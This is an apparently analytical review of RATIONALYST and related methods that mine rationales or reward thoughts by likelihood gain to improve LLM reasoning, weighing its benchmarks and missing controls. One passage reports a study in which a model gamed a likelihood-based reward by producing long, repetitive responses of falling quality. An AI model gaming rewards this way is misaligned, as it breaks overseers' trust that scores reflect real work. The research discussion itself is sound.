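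| Pile: general web pages | 266,600 | 853,200 | 2.9% | 24,700 | 0 |
| Pile: HackerNews | 5,800 | 24,400 | 9.4% | 2,300 | 0 |
| Pile: Wikipedia | 4,200 | 23,000 | 7.8% | 1,800 | 0 |
| Pile: GitHub | 19,900 | 45,800 | 2.6% | 1,200 | 0 |
| Pile: PubMed Central | 4,900 | 18,600 | 3.2% | 600 | 0 |

Of the roughly 79,000 rationales, about 65,000 came from the Pile and about 14,000 from the two reasoning datasets. Over half of the Pile rationales came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that made up only 7% of the selected documents. Jiang and colleagues think this is because StackExchange contains more reasoning and its format suits their reasoning tasks. The supervisor therefore learned more from answers to technical questions, and less from writing in general, than the size of the Pile suggests.

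Only about 6% of the rationales proposed for the Pile passed the filter, even with a threshold of zero. This low yield could mean either that the documents contain little reasoning a model can recover, or that an eight-billion-parameter model is poor at recovering it. The team expected a stronger model to extract better rationales but lacked the computing power to try one.

For GSM8K and ECQA, the team marked 100 examples by hand, half good and half bad, and set the thresholds so that 95% of the rationales that passed were accurate. They accepted a lower yield because unlabelled text is plentiful. On the Pile they marked no examples, because its sources vary so much, and accepted any rationale that reduced the loss at all. About four-fifths of the final training set therefore came through a filter whose accuracy nobody had measured.

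Even with a threshold of zero, 94% of the rationales proposed for the Pile failed the filter. An inserted sentence interrupts the text, which can make the next words harder to predict, and a rationale must help enough to offset this. But passing the filter isn't evidence of sound reasoning. In a manual review, the team found that most of the "filtered" rationales from the Pile described the preceding text instead of guiding what came next. The context suggests that "filtered" means rejected here, though the team uses the same word elsewhere for rationales that passed.

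### Can a bad rationale have a high likelihood gain?

A rationale can make text more predictable just by stating what comes next. Suppose a solution to the face-mask problem ends with "12", and the model gives that token a probability of 0.1. If a rationale just before it says that the result will be 12, the probability might rise to 0.95. The gain from that token would be about 2.25, well above the GSM8K threshold, even though the rationale contains no reasoning. *RORA* (2024), a method for evaluating rationales, addresses this problem, called label leakage. It identifies the part of a rationale that reveals the answer and makes the scoring model unlearn it, so that only the remaining content counts towards the score.

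Rationales extracted this way can leak the text they should help to predict, because the model has the whole document in its prompt when it inserts them. The supervisor has only the steps written so far. If it trained on many rationales that copied from later text, it would learn to guess results instead of suggesting how to find them. The examples in the prompts mostly avoid this by naming a calculation without giving its result. Hand-marking may also have caught some leaks on GSM8K and ECQA, but there was no such check on the Pile.

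A less obvious weakness is that one surprising token can decide the result. If a rationale raises the probability of the first token from 0.001 to 0.01, the gain is 2.3 even if nothing else changes. That token may be a name or an odd word choice with no bearing on the reasoning. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) scores a related task, in which a model reads part of a mathematical text and writes something intended to help predict the rest. The benchmark measures the resulting rise in likelihood, and includes a clipped version of the score so that a few extremely improbable tokens don't outweigh an otherwise reasonable continuation. It also includes tests for shortcuts, which would be useful for mined rationales too.

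Sentences that only introduce what comes next can also pass the filter. One of the inserted sentences in the golf-ball example only says that it is time to give the final answer. This makes the words "The answer is" more likely and may help a solver stop at the right moment, but it doesn't help with the arithmetic.

Likelihood can still be a useful measure, and researchers have since used it widely to train solvers. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared several ways to reward a chain of thought according to how likely it makes a reference answer. The logarithm of the probability was the only reward that did well in every setting, including long answers that no program could check. Rewards based on the probability itself failed on long answers because the numbers were too close to zero. For example, a 100-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token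 has a total probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Raising each token's probability to 0.55 leaves the total practically at zero, but raises its logarithm from −69 to −60, a clear signal. The rationale filter uses logarithms, so it avoids this problem.

The likelihood of later text can also serve as feedback on separate parts of a solution. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes P2S, a 2026 method that starts from a question with a known answer. It generates several solutions, filters them and selects the one that makes the answer most likely. It then rewards each part of a new solution by how much it helps predict a later part of the selected solution. P2S applies likelihood gain to steps, but unlike mining from ordinary text, it requires a reference answer.

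### Training the supervisor

Each training example pairs a rationale with the text before it. The team fine-tuned another copy of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on the 79,000 examples to serve as a supervisor, which would write a suitable rationale for any partial text. They also used LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct to extract and filter the rationales and, in the main experiments, to solve the problems. The supervisor therefore had no knowledge from a stronger model to pass on, so any improvement had to come from the choice of rationales and how the supervisor used them.

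"Pretraining" is a loose name for this step. It usually means the first and longest stage of a language model's training, which now covers trillions of tokens. Even at 50 tokens each, the 79,000 rationales would total about four million tokens, and the model had already been pretrained and tuned to follow instructions. The word does fit in that the rationales came largely from general text and the team trained one supervisor for many tasks. The July 2025 conference version kept "Pre-training Process-Supervision" in its title, but a later preprint replaced it with "Mining Implicit Rationales", which describes the method better.

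Training on the selected documents themselves would have been simpler. Jiang and colleagues argue that it would help less, because many language models have already trained on the Pile, whereas the rationales are new and concentrate on the reasoning. This argument is reasonable, but they did not test it.

Keeping the supervisor separate from the solver also made the method simpler, and in principle it lets the supervisor guide any solver, including one that can't be retrained. *Quiet-STaR* and *RLP* (2025) instead train the solver itself to produce thoughts that help it predict text.

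### Guiding a solver one sentence at a time

The solver receives a few worked examples and an instruction to add only one sentence at a time. Each sentence counts as a step. In the version that the team used for its main results, the procedure is as follows:

1. The supervisor reads the question and the steps so far, and writes a rationale for the next step.
2. The solver proposes three candidates for that step.
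3. A program computes how probable each candidate is, given the rationale, and adds the most probable one to the solution.
4. The cycle repeats until the solver states its answer.

One published example is to find xy in a MATH problem where 2x − 9y = 14 and 6x = 42 + y. The supervisor's first rationale was to isolate y in the second equation, and the solver wrote y = 6x − 42. The next two rationales were to substitute this into the first equation and simplify, which gave x = 7. The last two were to use x to find y and then multiply them, which gave y = 0 and a product of 0. No mined rationale came from MATH, so the supervisor had at least learned to write sensible plans for problems outside the two datasets that supplied its mathematics and commonsense examples.

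The procedure is a narrow form of the beam search described earlier, because the program keeps only one partial solution at each step. If it chooses badly, it cannot return to a rejected candidate. It also depends on the solver, because even a perfect choice cannot help when none of the candidates is sound. Three independent attempts will include at least one sound step 94% of the time if the solver has a 60% chance of writing one on each attempt, but only 27% of the time if that chance is 10%.

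### The supervisor does not judge whether a step is correct

The score in this method measures how well a step fits a rationale that the supervisor wrote without seeing any of the candidates. A process reward model's scores instead estimate whether a step is correct or how likely the solver is to succeed.

The algebra problem shows how far apart fit and correctness can be. Suppose the supervisor has just proposed substituting y = 6x − 42 into the first equation, and the solver offers these three candidates (invented here for illustration):

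| Candidate step | Correct? | Fits the rationale? |
|---|---|---|
| 2x − 9(6x − 42) = 14 | Yes | Yes |
| 2x − 9(6x + 42) = 14 | No | Yes |
| Multiply the second equation by nine and subtract the first, so 52x = 364 | Yes | No |

The rationale makes both substitutions more likely, although one of them has the wrong sign. The program may still score the correct one higher, because a model that is good at algebra gives correct algebra a higher probability. But that difference comes from the model's existing ability in algebra, and the rationale adds little to it. The third candidate is correct and reaches x = 7 sooner, but it would probably get a low score because it doesn't follow the plan.

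This kind of supervision should therefore help most when a solver's main problem is losing track of what to do next, and less when the solver chooses the right step but carries it out wrongly. The method might also transfer more easily than step labels, because "Check the remaining answer choices" is useful advice in many subjects, while checking a step in a medical argument requires medical knowledge. However, a high score is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound, since a solution could follow every rationale and still contain a false claim at each step.

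The filter also measures a rise in probability, whereas the program chooses steps by how probable each candidate is once the rationale is in place. For example, a rationale might raise one candidate's probability from 0.30 to 0.36 and another's from 0.05 to 0.25. The program would choose the first because it is still more probable, even though the rationale helps the second far more. A candidate with conventional wording can therefore be chosen without being better reasoned.

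*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports an experiment in which this preference became a training target. A model was rewarded for responses that were highly probable given the request, provided that they also passed an automatic check. The average log-probability per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, equivalent to a typical token probability rising from about 0.22 to 0.51. The response quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91, and the average length more than tripled, from 485 to 1,677 tokens. Much of the extra text was repetition, and the share of unique two-token sequences fell from 71% to 18%.

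Choosing among three sentences is much safer than this, because the worst outcome at each step is the least suitable of three ordinary candidates.

### Implicit and explicit supervision

Jiang and colleagues call the procedure above implicit supervision, because the solver never receives the rationale. They compared it with explicit supervision, which adds the rationale to the solver's prompt before the solver writes its next step. For the comparison, they describe training one supervisor on rationales from GSM8K and another on rationales from ECQA, and testing each on its own task.

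| Method | GSM8K | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 77.6% | 72.6% |
| Explicit supervision | 77.5% | 72.2% |
| Implicit supervision | 80.3% | 74.5% |

Implicit supervision did better on both. Surprisingly, explicit supervision, in which the solver reads the rationale, did slightly worse than no supervisor. After checking the solutions by hand, the team concluded that implicit supervision is more robust to mistakes in the rationales. A flawed rationale can still point towards the best candidate, but a solver that reads it may follow it into an error.

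Suppose the supervisor wrongly proposes adding the 23 lost golf balls to the original 58. Under explicit supervision, the solver may follow this advice and add them. Under implicit supervision, the solver writes its candidates without the advice, so if all three subtract, the program has to choose a subtraction and the mistake does no harm. However, good advice is wasted if none of the three candidates matches it. The results suggest that, at least with an eight-billion-parameter supervisor, flawed advice was common enough for the protection to matter more than this drawback. Explicit supervision might work better than implicit supervision with a better supervisor, or with a solver that can recognise and ignore bad advice.

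The size of the difference is uncertain. On GSM8K it amounts to 37 of 1,319 questions, and random sampling could easily produce a gap of one or two points on a test of that size. The two tasks agree, which makes a real difference more likely. It is also not certain which supervisors produced the figures. Elsewhere, the same paper reports 80.3% and 74.5% for a single supervisor trained on both datasets. Two separately trained supervisors could match those results to the decimal, but it seems more likely that the paper describes the same results in two ways.

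Implicit supervision also takes more computation. For a five-step solution, the supervisor writes five rationales, the solver writes 15 candidate steps, and a model reads each candidate again to compute its probability. Explicit supervision needs only five rationales and five steps. Computing a probability takes less computation than writing the same text, because the model can process the whole candidate at once, so most of the additional computation goes into the ten discarded steps and the rationales. A process reward model that chose among the same 15 candidates would also have to read them all, but it wouldn't need the rationales. Implicit supervision also requires access to token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide, while explicit supervision works with any solver that accepts text.

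## Did supervision learned from mined rationales carry over to other tasks?

RATIONALYST improved the solver's accuracy by a modest two to six percentage points on all seven benchmarks that Jiang and colleagues tried, including five that were not a source of its rationales. How much of the improvement counts as transfer depends on which rationales produced it, and on whether a simpler way of choosing steps would have worked as well.

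Every test used implicit supervision, with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct as the solver. The baseline picked one of the solver's three candidate steps at random, which amounts to a single ordinary attempt at the question. The team trained one version of the supervisor on only the 14,000 rationales taken from GSM8K and ECQA, and another on those plus the 65,000 from the Pile.

| Benchmark | Type of question | No supervisor | Supervisor without the Pile | Supervisor with the Pile | Total gain (points) |
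|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 77.6% | 80.3% | 81.6% | 4.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.0% | 31.4% | 32.5% | 4.5 |
| ECQA | Everyday common sense | 72.6% | 74.5% | 75.2% | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation of a scene | 58.2% | 59.1% | 60.3% | 2.1 |
| ProofWriter | Deducing whether a statement follows from given rules | 86.4% | 88.2% | 90.7% | 4.3 |
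| ARC | School science, harder subset | 77.6% | 78.8% | 80.7% | 3.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | College-level questions in 14 subjects | 39.6% | 41.2% | 45.3% | 5.7 |

These gains average 3.8 points, although the abstract by Jiang and colleagues gives 3.9. The difference probably comes from ECQA, where the paper reports 75.2% for the full supervisor in two tables and 76.2% in a third. The higher figure would bring the average to 3.9. The Hugging Face page that distributes the trained model, *Rationalyst reasoning datasets*, lists 75.2%.

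The paper reports no error bars or repeated runs, but the test sizes allow a rough check. Treating the two scores on each benchmark as independent samples gives a 95% margin of 1.3 points for MMLU-Pro, 1.4 for HellaSwag, 1.8 for MATH, 3.1 for GSM8K, 3.3 for ARC and 3.6 for ProofWriter, which had only 600 questions. Only the gain on ARC falls inside its margin. ECQA is harder to judge because the paper lists 17,944 validation questions, more than twice the size of the training set, which is probably a mistake. These margins reflect only chance differences in which questions were in the test. Training the supervisor again could also change the scores, and nobody has measured by how much.

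### What did the Pile add?

The comparison between the two supervisors is the strongest evidence for transfer because almost everything else is the same. The same solver proposes the steps, the same program ranks them in the same way, and both supervisors start from the same model. On the five benchmarks that supplied no rationales, the average gain over the baseline was 1.8 points without the Pile and 3.9 with it.

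The two sets of rationales also helped in different places:

| Benchmarks | Average gain without the Pile | Added by the Pile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and ECQA, which supplied rationales | 2.3 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| MATH | 3.4 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| HellaSwag, ProofWriter, ARC and MMLU-Pro | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.8 |

Most of the gain on MATH came without the Pile, which makes sense because the supervisor had already learned to plan calculations from GSM8K. On the last four benchmarks, most of the gain came from the Pile. This pattern fits Jiang and colleagues' suggestion that web text exposes the supervisor to more kinds of reasoning and to specialised knowledge that the two smaller datasets lack.

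Some of the transfer without the Pile may depend on question format. HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests, as is ECQA, whose rationales often include suggestions to check the remaining answer choices. The smaller supervisor gained 1.8 points, or about 11 questions, on ProofWriter, which does not closely resemble either source.

The comparison has two main weaknesses. First, the full supervisor trained on more than five times as many rationales, so their quantity may have mattered as well as their source. A supervisor trained on 14,000 rationales from the Pile alone would have separated these effects. It would also have shown whether ordinary text is enough, which is the more interesting question for subjects that have no worked solutions to mine.

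Second, most of the differences are small. The Pile's contribution exceeds the margin of sampling error only on MMLU-Pro, where 4.1 points correspond to about 490 questions. All seven differences point the same way, which would happen once in 64 times if each were an independent coin toss. But they aren't fully independent, because one lucky training run would improve all seven scores.

The MMLU-Pro result is therefore much of the evidence that the supervision carried over, but the paper gives only an overall score for it. The benchmark's 14 subjects include mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as law and history. Over half of the Pile rationales came from StackExchange, so the gain could be concentrated in the technical subjects. A breakdown by subject would show whether the supervisor helped with legal or historical reasoning.

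### Would ranking steps by probability have worked without rationales?

The program could also rank the candidates without a rationale, by keeping the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. The paper doesn't report testing this, so some of the gain over the random baseline might come from the ranking rather than from anything the supervisor wrote.

Suppose the solver writes a correct next step 70% of the time, and the model also gives that step the highest probability. Picking one of three candidates at random is correct 70% of the time, while picking the most probable is correct whenever at least one candidate is, which is 97% of the time. On a harder question, the solver might write the correct step only 30% of the time, and the model might give a wrong step the highest probability. Picking the most probable candidate would then be correct less than 3% of the time, because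 all three candidates would have to be correct. Ranking by probability therefore amplifies the solver's existing tendencies, and could help or hurt overall.

One piece of indirect evidence that the rationales contributed concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The team used 0.7 in all experiments instead of the conventional 0, at which a model always writes the most probable token. They report that this slightly lowered accuracy on GSM8K but raised it on ProofWriter. Always taking the most probable token is similar to always taking the most probable step, so ranking steps without rationales might have slightly raised accuracy on GSM8K and lowered it on ProofWriter. Yet RATIONALYST achieved one of its larger gains on ProofWriter.

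Explicit supervision scored slightly below the baseline. In the published algorithm, it also samples several candidates and keeps the most probable, so it takes about as much compute as implicit supervision. Choosing probable steps therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement, although flawed rationales may have cancelled out a benefit from the ranking.

Neither observation replaces the missing control. An even better control would give the program a rationale written for a different problem. If accuracy still rose, the content of the rationales could not be the reason. This test matters most for the 1.8-point gain without the Pile. The further two-point gain from the Pile is less in doubt, because both supervisors used the same ranking.

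### How new were the test tasks?

Those two points have a different weakness, because the team chose the Pile documents for their similarity to an average of the tested benchmarks. HellaSwag, ARC and the others therefore influenced which text the supervisor learned from, although they supplied no rationales.

This probably helps only a little, because an average over competition mathematics, school science and everyday scenes cannot resemble any one benchmark very closely, a similarity threshold of 0.3 is loose, and the selection uses no answers or step labels. Someone who wanted to apply the method to contract law could collect typical questions and select documents in the same way. The results therefore support the claim that one supervisor can help with several tasks known in advance, but they don't show whether it would help with a task that nobody had considered when selecting the text.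 To test that, the team could have left one benchmark out of the average, selected the documents again and trained a new supervisor.

Overlap between the training text and the test questions would be more serious. The Pile dates from 2020, before GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro, so it cannot contain copies of those benchmarks. It could still contain competition or examination questions that their compilers later collected, and it could contain copies of ARC and HellaSwag, which are older. The paper does not describe any search for test questions in the selected documents.

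Jiang and colleagues describe two precautions against a related problem, the leakage of answers into the rationales. They trained the supervisor to write rationales, never the benchmarks' own solutions, and they say they told the extracting model to leave answers out. The printed prompts contain no such instruction, although most of their worked examples leave the answers out. Neither precaution would remove a document that contained a test question, because both concern what a rationale reveals about its own document.

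Jiang and colleagues used LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct for every role. It generated the rationales, filtered them for usefulness, and served as the solver that the trained supervisor guided. This rules out help from a stronger model. Although they designed the supervisor to work with any solver, they tested it only with this one.

### Did it do better than other verifiers?

The technology news site The Decoder reported that RATIONALYST outperformed larger verifier models such as GPT-4. That claim rests on a comparison on two benchmarks:

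| Method of choosing | GSM8K | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among three steps | 77.6% | 72.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B scores each partial solution | 77.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4 scores each partial solution | 80.0% | 74.7% |
| ORM trained on the benchmark's training set | 79.2% | 74.3% |
| RATIONALYST without the Pile | 80.3% | 74.5% |
| RATIONALYST with the Pile | 81.6% | 76.2% (75.2% elsewhere) |

The LLaMA-3-8B row is a useful comparison because RATIONALYST starts from the same model. When Jiang and colleagues only prompted LLaMA-3-8B to score partial solutions, it did slightly worse than a random choice. They looked through its judgements and concluded that it had trouble telling its own outputs apart. It became a useful supervisor when they trained it to write rationales and ranked steps by how well each fitted those rationales.

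RATIONALYST's lead over GPT-4 is less secure. On GSM8K it is 1.6 points, or 21 questions, which could easily be due to sampling error. On ECQA it is either 1.5 or 0.5 points, depending on which of the two published scores is right. When RATIONALYST was trained without data from the Pile, it was 0.2 points behind GPT-4 on ECQA.

The scoring method also put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. GPT-4 had to give each partial solution a whole-number score from 0 to 3, so three sound candidates could all get a 3 even if one made more progress than the others. RATIONALYST's probabilities almost never tie. It would have been fairer to have GPT-4 compare the three candidates directly, or write a rationale as RATIONALYST does. GPT-4 was also no longer OpenAI's strongest model when the paper first appeared in October 2024.

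The ORMs had the advantage of training on the same benchmark they judged. Jiang and colleagues attribute RATIONALYST's lead over the ORMs to the richer feedback from supervising each step. That is plausible on GSM8K, although the version without the Pile rationales led by only 1.1 points. On ECQA that version led by 0.2 points, so most of the full supervisor's lead there came with the Pile rationales, which the ORM did not have. The paper also doesn't state how many complete solutions each ORM chose from, and an ORM has a much better chance of finding a right one among 64 than among three.

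The comparison did not include a trained PRM. This is a surprising gap, because the method is meant to provide process supervision without step labels and would therefore replace a PRM. Math-Shepherd, which the paper cites, had shown in 2023 how to train one for GSM8K and MATH. There was less to compare with outside mathematics at the time. VersaPRM has since supplied a PRM for many subjects, but its MMLU-Pro results use a different baseline, so the two sets of scores cannot show which method is better.

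RATIONALYST was trained on rationales mined from both of the benchmarks used to compare it with GPT-4 and the ORMs, so its lead over them, even if real, was measured on familiar tasks. On the other five benchmarks, it was compared only with a random choice of steps and the smaller version of RATIONALYST.

### Majority voting and computation

A guided solution takes at least as much compute as three ordinary ones, because the solver writes three candidates for every step. With the same compute, a program could generate three complete solutions and take the most frequent answer.

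The main results don't include voting over three solutions, which might be a strong baseline. If the solver had the same 77.6% chance of success on every GSM8K question and its attempts were independent, at least two of three attempts would be right 87% of the time, well above RATIONALYST's 81.6%. The real figure would be lower, because some questions are much harder than others and a solver tends to repeat its mistakes, but it could still exceed 81.6%.

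In a voting experiment described in an appendix, the team sampled 64 solutions per question on GSM8K and MATH and found that accuracy improved on both "with the help of RATIONALYST". The description doesn't include the size of the improvement. The solver writes as much text for 64 guided solutions as for about 192 unguided ones, not counting the rationales. If the team compared the guided solutions with voting over 64 unguided ones, some of the improvement may come from the additional computation.

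Jiang and colleagues left multiple-choice tests out of this experiment because they thought voting might inflate scores there. As a result, none of the evidence on tasks outside mathematics includes a voting baseline. Comparing scores with and without a supervisor would still have been informative, because a short list of options makes guessing easier in both cases.

The team regard the extra computation as small because ordinary beam search also samples and scores several candidates, and the rationales are short. The comparison is fair, but the baseline in the main table doesn't use beam search. The introduction refers to a separate analysis of the overhead, which the revised paper doesn't contain.

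### Better answers or better reasoning?

All seven benchmarks score only final answers, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that RATIONALYST made the steps sounder. A supervisor might also remove bad steps that had not affected the answer, and the scores would not improve.

The evidence on reasoning is informal. Jiang and colleagues read some of the rationales that RATIONALYST produced for MATH problems and judged them useful for following the solver's reasoning. They also found them easier to understand than the thoughts written by a solver trained with Quiet-STaR. They don't report how many rationales they read or how many were wrong. They attribute the difference in clarity to Quiet-STaR rewarding thoughts for accuracy and not for clarity. But the filter for RATIONALYST's rationales doesn't reward clarity either, so the worked examples in the extraction prompts, which are short, readable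 plans, seem a more likely cause.

A direct test would be to take guided and unguided solutions that reach the right answer and have people mark their steps, as Uesato and colleagues did. Marking 200 solutions of each kind would be a small project compared with mining the Pile.

### Later tests

No independent replication of RATIONALYST appears to have been published, nor any comparison of it with a trained PRM. Jiang and colleagues revised the paper in June 2025, more than eight months after the first version. The revision lists the small range of tasks and rival verifiers among its limitations. They planned to add more of each, draw rationales from other reasoning datasets, and vary the mix of web text to better understand how far the method generalises. They also hoped to extract rationales from larger collections of mathematical web pages, but could not afford to.

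Other researchers could run several of the missing controls without new training, because the team released their code, data and trained model. These controls are ranking steps without a rationale, voting over three solutions and guiding a different solver. Researchers would first need to check which version of the supervisor they had downloaded. Its name on Hugging Face refers only to reasoning datasets, which suggests the version trained without the Pile, but its description gives the training data and scores of the full version.

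The gains may not extend to every task. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) found that rationales sometimes reduce the performance of models that use them, and that their effect depends on how difficult the task is. The study didn't test RATIONALYST, which leaves the solver unchanged, but task difficulty could affect RATIONALYST's gains too.

The solver, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, is also dated. It solved 28% of MATH problems in these experiments, and its short solutions often left room for a supervisor to suggest the next step. Newer reasoning models generate long chains of thought that include planning, checking and revision. A supervisor that supplies the next step of a plan may help these models less, and an eight-billion-parameter supervisor may also suggest worse steps than they would generate on their own.

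## Does training the solver itself on rationales improve reasoning on new tasks?

The other design for rationale pretraining trains the solver itself on rationales instead of adding a supervisor. Experiments with this design cover more models and have better controls, and in several of them the solver improved on tasks outside the training text. The gains tend to be largest immediately after this training and usually shrink once all the models being compared are trained further on reasoning problems.

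### Keeping the rationales that reach the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced the Self-Taught Reasoner, the method that Uesato and colleagues later used for outcome supervision. It needs questions with known answers and a handful of worked examples, but no other human solutions. Each round has four steps:

1. The solver reads the examples, then writes a rationale and an answer for every question in the training set.
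2. Where its answer is wrong, it tries again with the right answer in the prompt as a hint.
3. A program keeps the rationales that end in the right answer and removes the hints.
4. The team trains a fresh copy of the original model on these rationales, and this copy becomes the solver for the next round.

Without the hints, the solver would learn nothing from questions it cannot yet answer.

The solver was GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, it scored 72.5% after this training, compared with 60.0% after training on answers without rationales. GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% with answer-only training. On GSM8K, GPT-J scored 10.7% with rationales and 5.8% with answer-only training. Training on rationales improved accuracy more than training on answers alone, but each benchmark's training and test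 questions came from the same collection.

The only test of transfer used addition. Zelikman and colleagues trained a solver on sums of up to five digits, later included longer ones, and then tested it on sums of nine and ten digits that were not in its training data. It solved many of them. This is transfer to harder problems of the same type, since the procedure for adding two numbers is the same whatever their length.

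Bad rationales can pass the filter in step 3 by chance, about one time in five on a five-option question and about half the time on a yes-or-no question. Zelikman and colleagues tried to collect more rationales by making the solver's output more random. This produced more right answers with wrong reasoning. On arithmetic, the written working became meaningless and the solver stopped improving.

In *Shape of Thought* (2025), solvers with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters improved at mathematics, algorithmic puzzles and programming after training on solutions by more capable models, even though every solution ended in a wrong answer. They sometimes improved more than solvers trained on human solutions. The paper suggests that this happened because many of the wrong solutions consisted mostly of valid steps, and because models learn more easily from text written by another model. In support of the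 second reason, human solutions became more useful for training after a model had paraphrased them.

The two results are compatible if the benefit of training depends on how much of the reasoning is sound. A mostly correct solution with a slip near the end would then help the solver more than a lucky guess with meaningless steps, although filtering by final answer would keep only the guess. The results also mean that better scores after training are weak evidence that the rationales were correct.

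### Rationales for a thousand tasks

*The CoT Collection* (2023) tested transfer to new tasks more directly. It provides 1.84 million rationales for 1,060 tasks, whereas the earlier collection it extends had rationales for only nine. The team trained two versions of Flan-T5, a model that had already learned to follow instructions on many tasks, on the new rationales. They tested both on BIG-Bench-Hard, a set of difficult and varied tasks that the training did not include.

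Training Flan-T5 on rationales raised average accuracy by 4.34 points for the version with three billion parameters and by 2.60 points for the one with 11 billion. The trained models also learned better from a few examples on four specialised tasks, with gains of 2.24 and 2.37 points respectively. The baseline was Flan-T5 without the extra training, so these gains alone don't show how much of the improvement came from the rationales and how much from additional training. They still show that learning from rationales on many tasks can help a solver with other tasks, at least when the solver is small.

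### Thoughts between the words of web text

Both methods depend on collections of tasks with answers. *Quiet-STaR* replaced these with ordinary web pages. The solver, Mistral 7B, writes a short rationale after every token of a page. It then predicts the text that follows, using a learned weight to combine its predictions with and without the rationale.

At each position the solver tries several thoughts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The reward for a thought is

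log(probability of the next few tokens with this thought) − log(average probability across the thoughts tried there)

Suppose two thoughts give the next few tokens probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. The average is 0.2, so the first thought's reward is log(0.3 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.41. The second thought's reward is −0.69, but the team ignored negative rewards because doing so made training more stable.

The team then tested the solver on two tasks without training it on either. It had to answer without a visible chain of thought, which partly explains its low scores on GSM8K.

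| Text used for training | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.9% | 36.3% |
| Technical web pages | 10.9% | 47.2% |
| General web pages | 8.1% | 42.6% |

This was early evidence that a solver can learn to reason from ordinary text and apply that reasoning to a new task. Training on general pages helped less than training on technical ones, and longer thoughts gave larger gains. With visible reasoning and majority voting over eight solutions, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 40.6% to 47.7%, a difference of nine questions in a sample of only 128.

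*Quiet-STaR* also reports that scores on the two tasks eventually fell in several training runs. The team's explanation is that nothing in the training ties the thoughts to these tasks, so their function can drift. The method also requires extra computation, since 16-token thoughts add 1,600 tokens of thinking to a 100-token passage. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) tries to avoid this by training in stages, the last of which returns the solver to ordinary prediction without written thoughts.

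### Three ways to reward thinking in 2025

In 2025, three teams extended the idea to longer thoughts and newer models, using methods with similar names. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has the solver reason and then guess the next token. NVIDIA's *RLP* measures how much a thought raises the probability of the next token. Tencent's *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, or RLPT (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), has the solver predict a whole sentence.

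| Method | What the solver predicts | Reward for a thought | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement Pre-Training | The next token, or the next few | 1 if the guess exactly matches the text, otherwise 0 | The text |
| RLP | The next token | log(probability with the thought) − log(probability without a thought) | The text and the solver's own probabilities |
| RLPT | The next sentence, or one missing from the middle | 1 if the guess means the same as the start of the real continuation, otherwise 0 | The text and a judging model |

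Dong and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length. They trained it on 4,428 competition problems and their solutions, skipping tokens that a small model could easily predict. Before training, when the model reasoned first, its predictions exactly matched only 1.4% of the hardest tokens. After training, they matched 23.8%, compared with 20.4% for the original model when it predicted without reasoning.

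The same point can be made in many ways, so requiring a guess to match a whole sentence word for word would be hopeless. Li and colleagues therefore use a language model to compare meanings. At first they counted a guess as correct only if it matched exactly one sentence. This failed because sentences ranged from a single formula to most of a solution, so a good guess often covered two or three of them. Results improved when they accepted any guess that matched the beginning of the real text.

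### How RLP's reward resembles likelihood gain

RLP's reward has nearly the same formula as the likelihood gain that RATIONALYST uses as a filter. NVIDIA's explanatory page for *RLP* uses a sentence about how plants make food as an example. The solver generates a thought that the process relies on energy from the sun, which makes the next token, "sunlight", more likely. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is log(0.5) − log(0.2), or about 0.92. If "sunlight" were the first token after a rationale in RATIONALYST, the same rise would add the same amount to the likelihood gain.

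RLP ignores everything after the next token, while RATIONALYST's filter also counts later tokens, with smaller weights. RLP's thoughts are also less likely than mined rationales to leak the text that follows, because the solver sees only what comes before and has to guess the next word.

The main difference is what happens to the score. RATIONALYST uses it once, to decide which rationales a separate supervisor will learn from. RLP uses it to update the solver, which then writes new thoughts and earns new rewards. For each position the solver writes 16 thoughts, and the update depends on how each thought's reward compares with the average:

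advantage = 16/15 × (reward − average reward of the 16 thoughts)

RLP makes a thought more likely if it has a positive advantage, meaning its reward is above the group's average. In NVIDIA's example, four thoughts have rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30, so all four make the next token harder to predict. RATIONALYST's filter would reject them all, but RLP makes the last two more likely because they are above the average of −0.55. The NVIDIA team argues that this is sound because moving probability from worse thoughts to less bad ones raises the expected reward, and over many updates the thoughts can become useful.

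The paper doesn't mention that, in its published algorithm, the probability without a thought affects the reported reward but not the update. This probability is the same for all 16 thoughts at a position, so it cancels when the formula subtracts the average. RLP therefore trains the solver to favour one thought over another, as Quiet-STaR does, without directly testing whether thinking was better than not thinking.

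### Results outside the training text

Dong and colleagues trained only on mathematics, so their tests in other subjects measure transfer. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines. On MMLU-Pro, the average gain was 2.7 points across mathematics, physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science, and 1.8 points across the other nine subjects. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points in law and 4 in health, but fell by 3 in economics.

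These differences are small for the size of the test. The subject scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 questions per subject. If so, the gain in law is five questions, and the overall gain is about as large as the margin of sampling error. The paper also claims a lead of about 22 points on MMLU-Pro over a model with 32 billion parameters, but its table shows a lead of 14.6 points, and the larger model was tested without reasoning.

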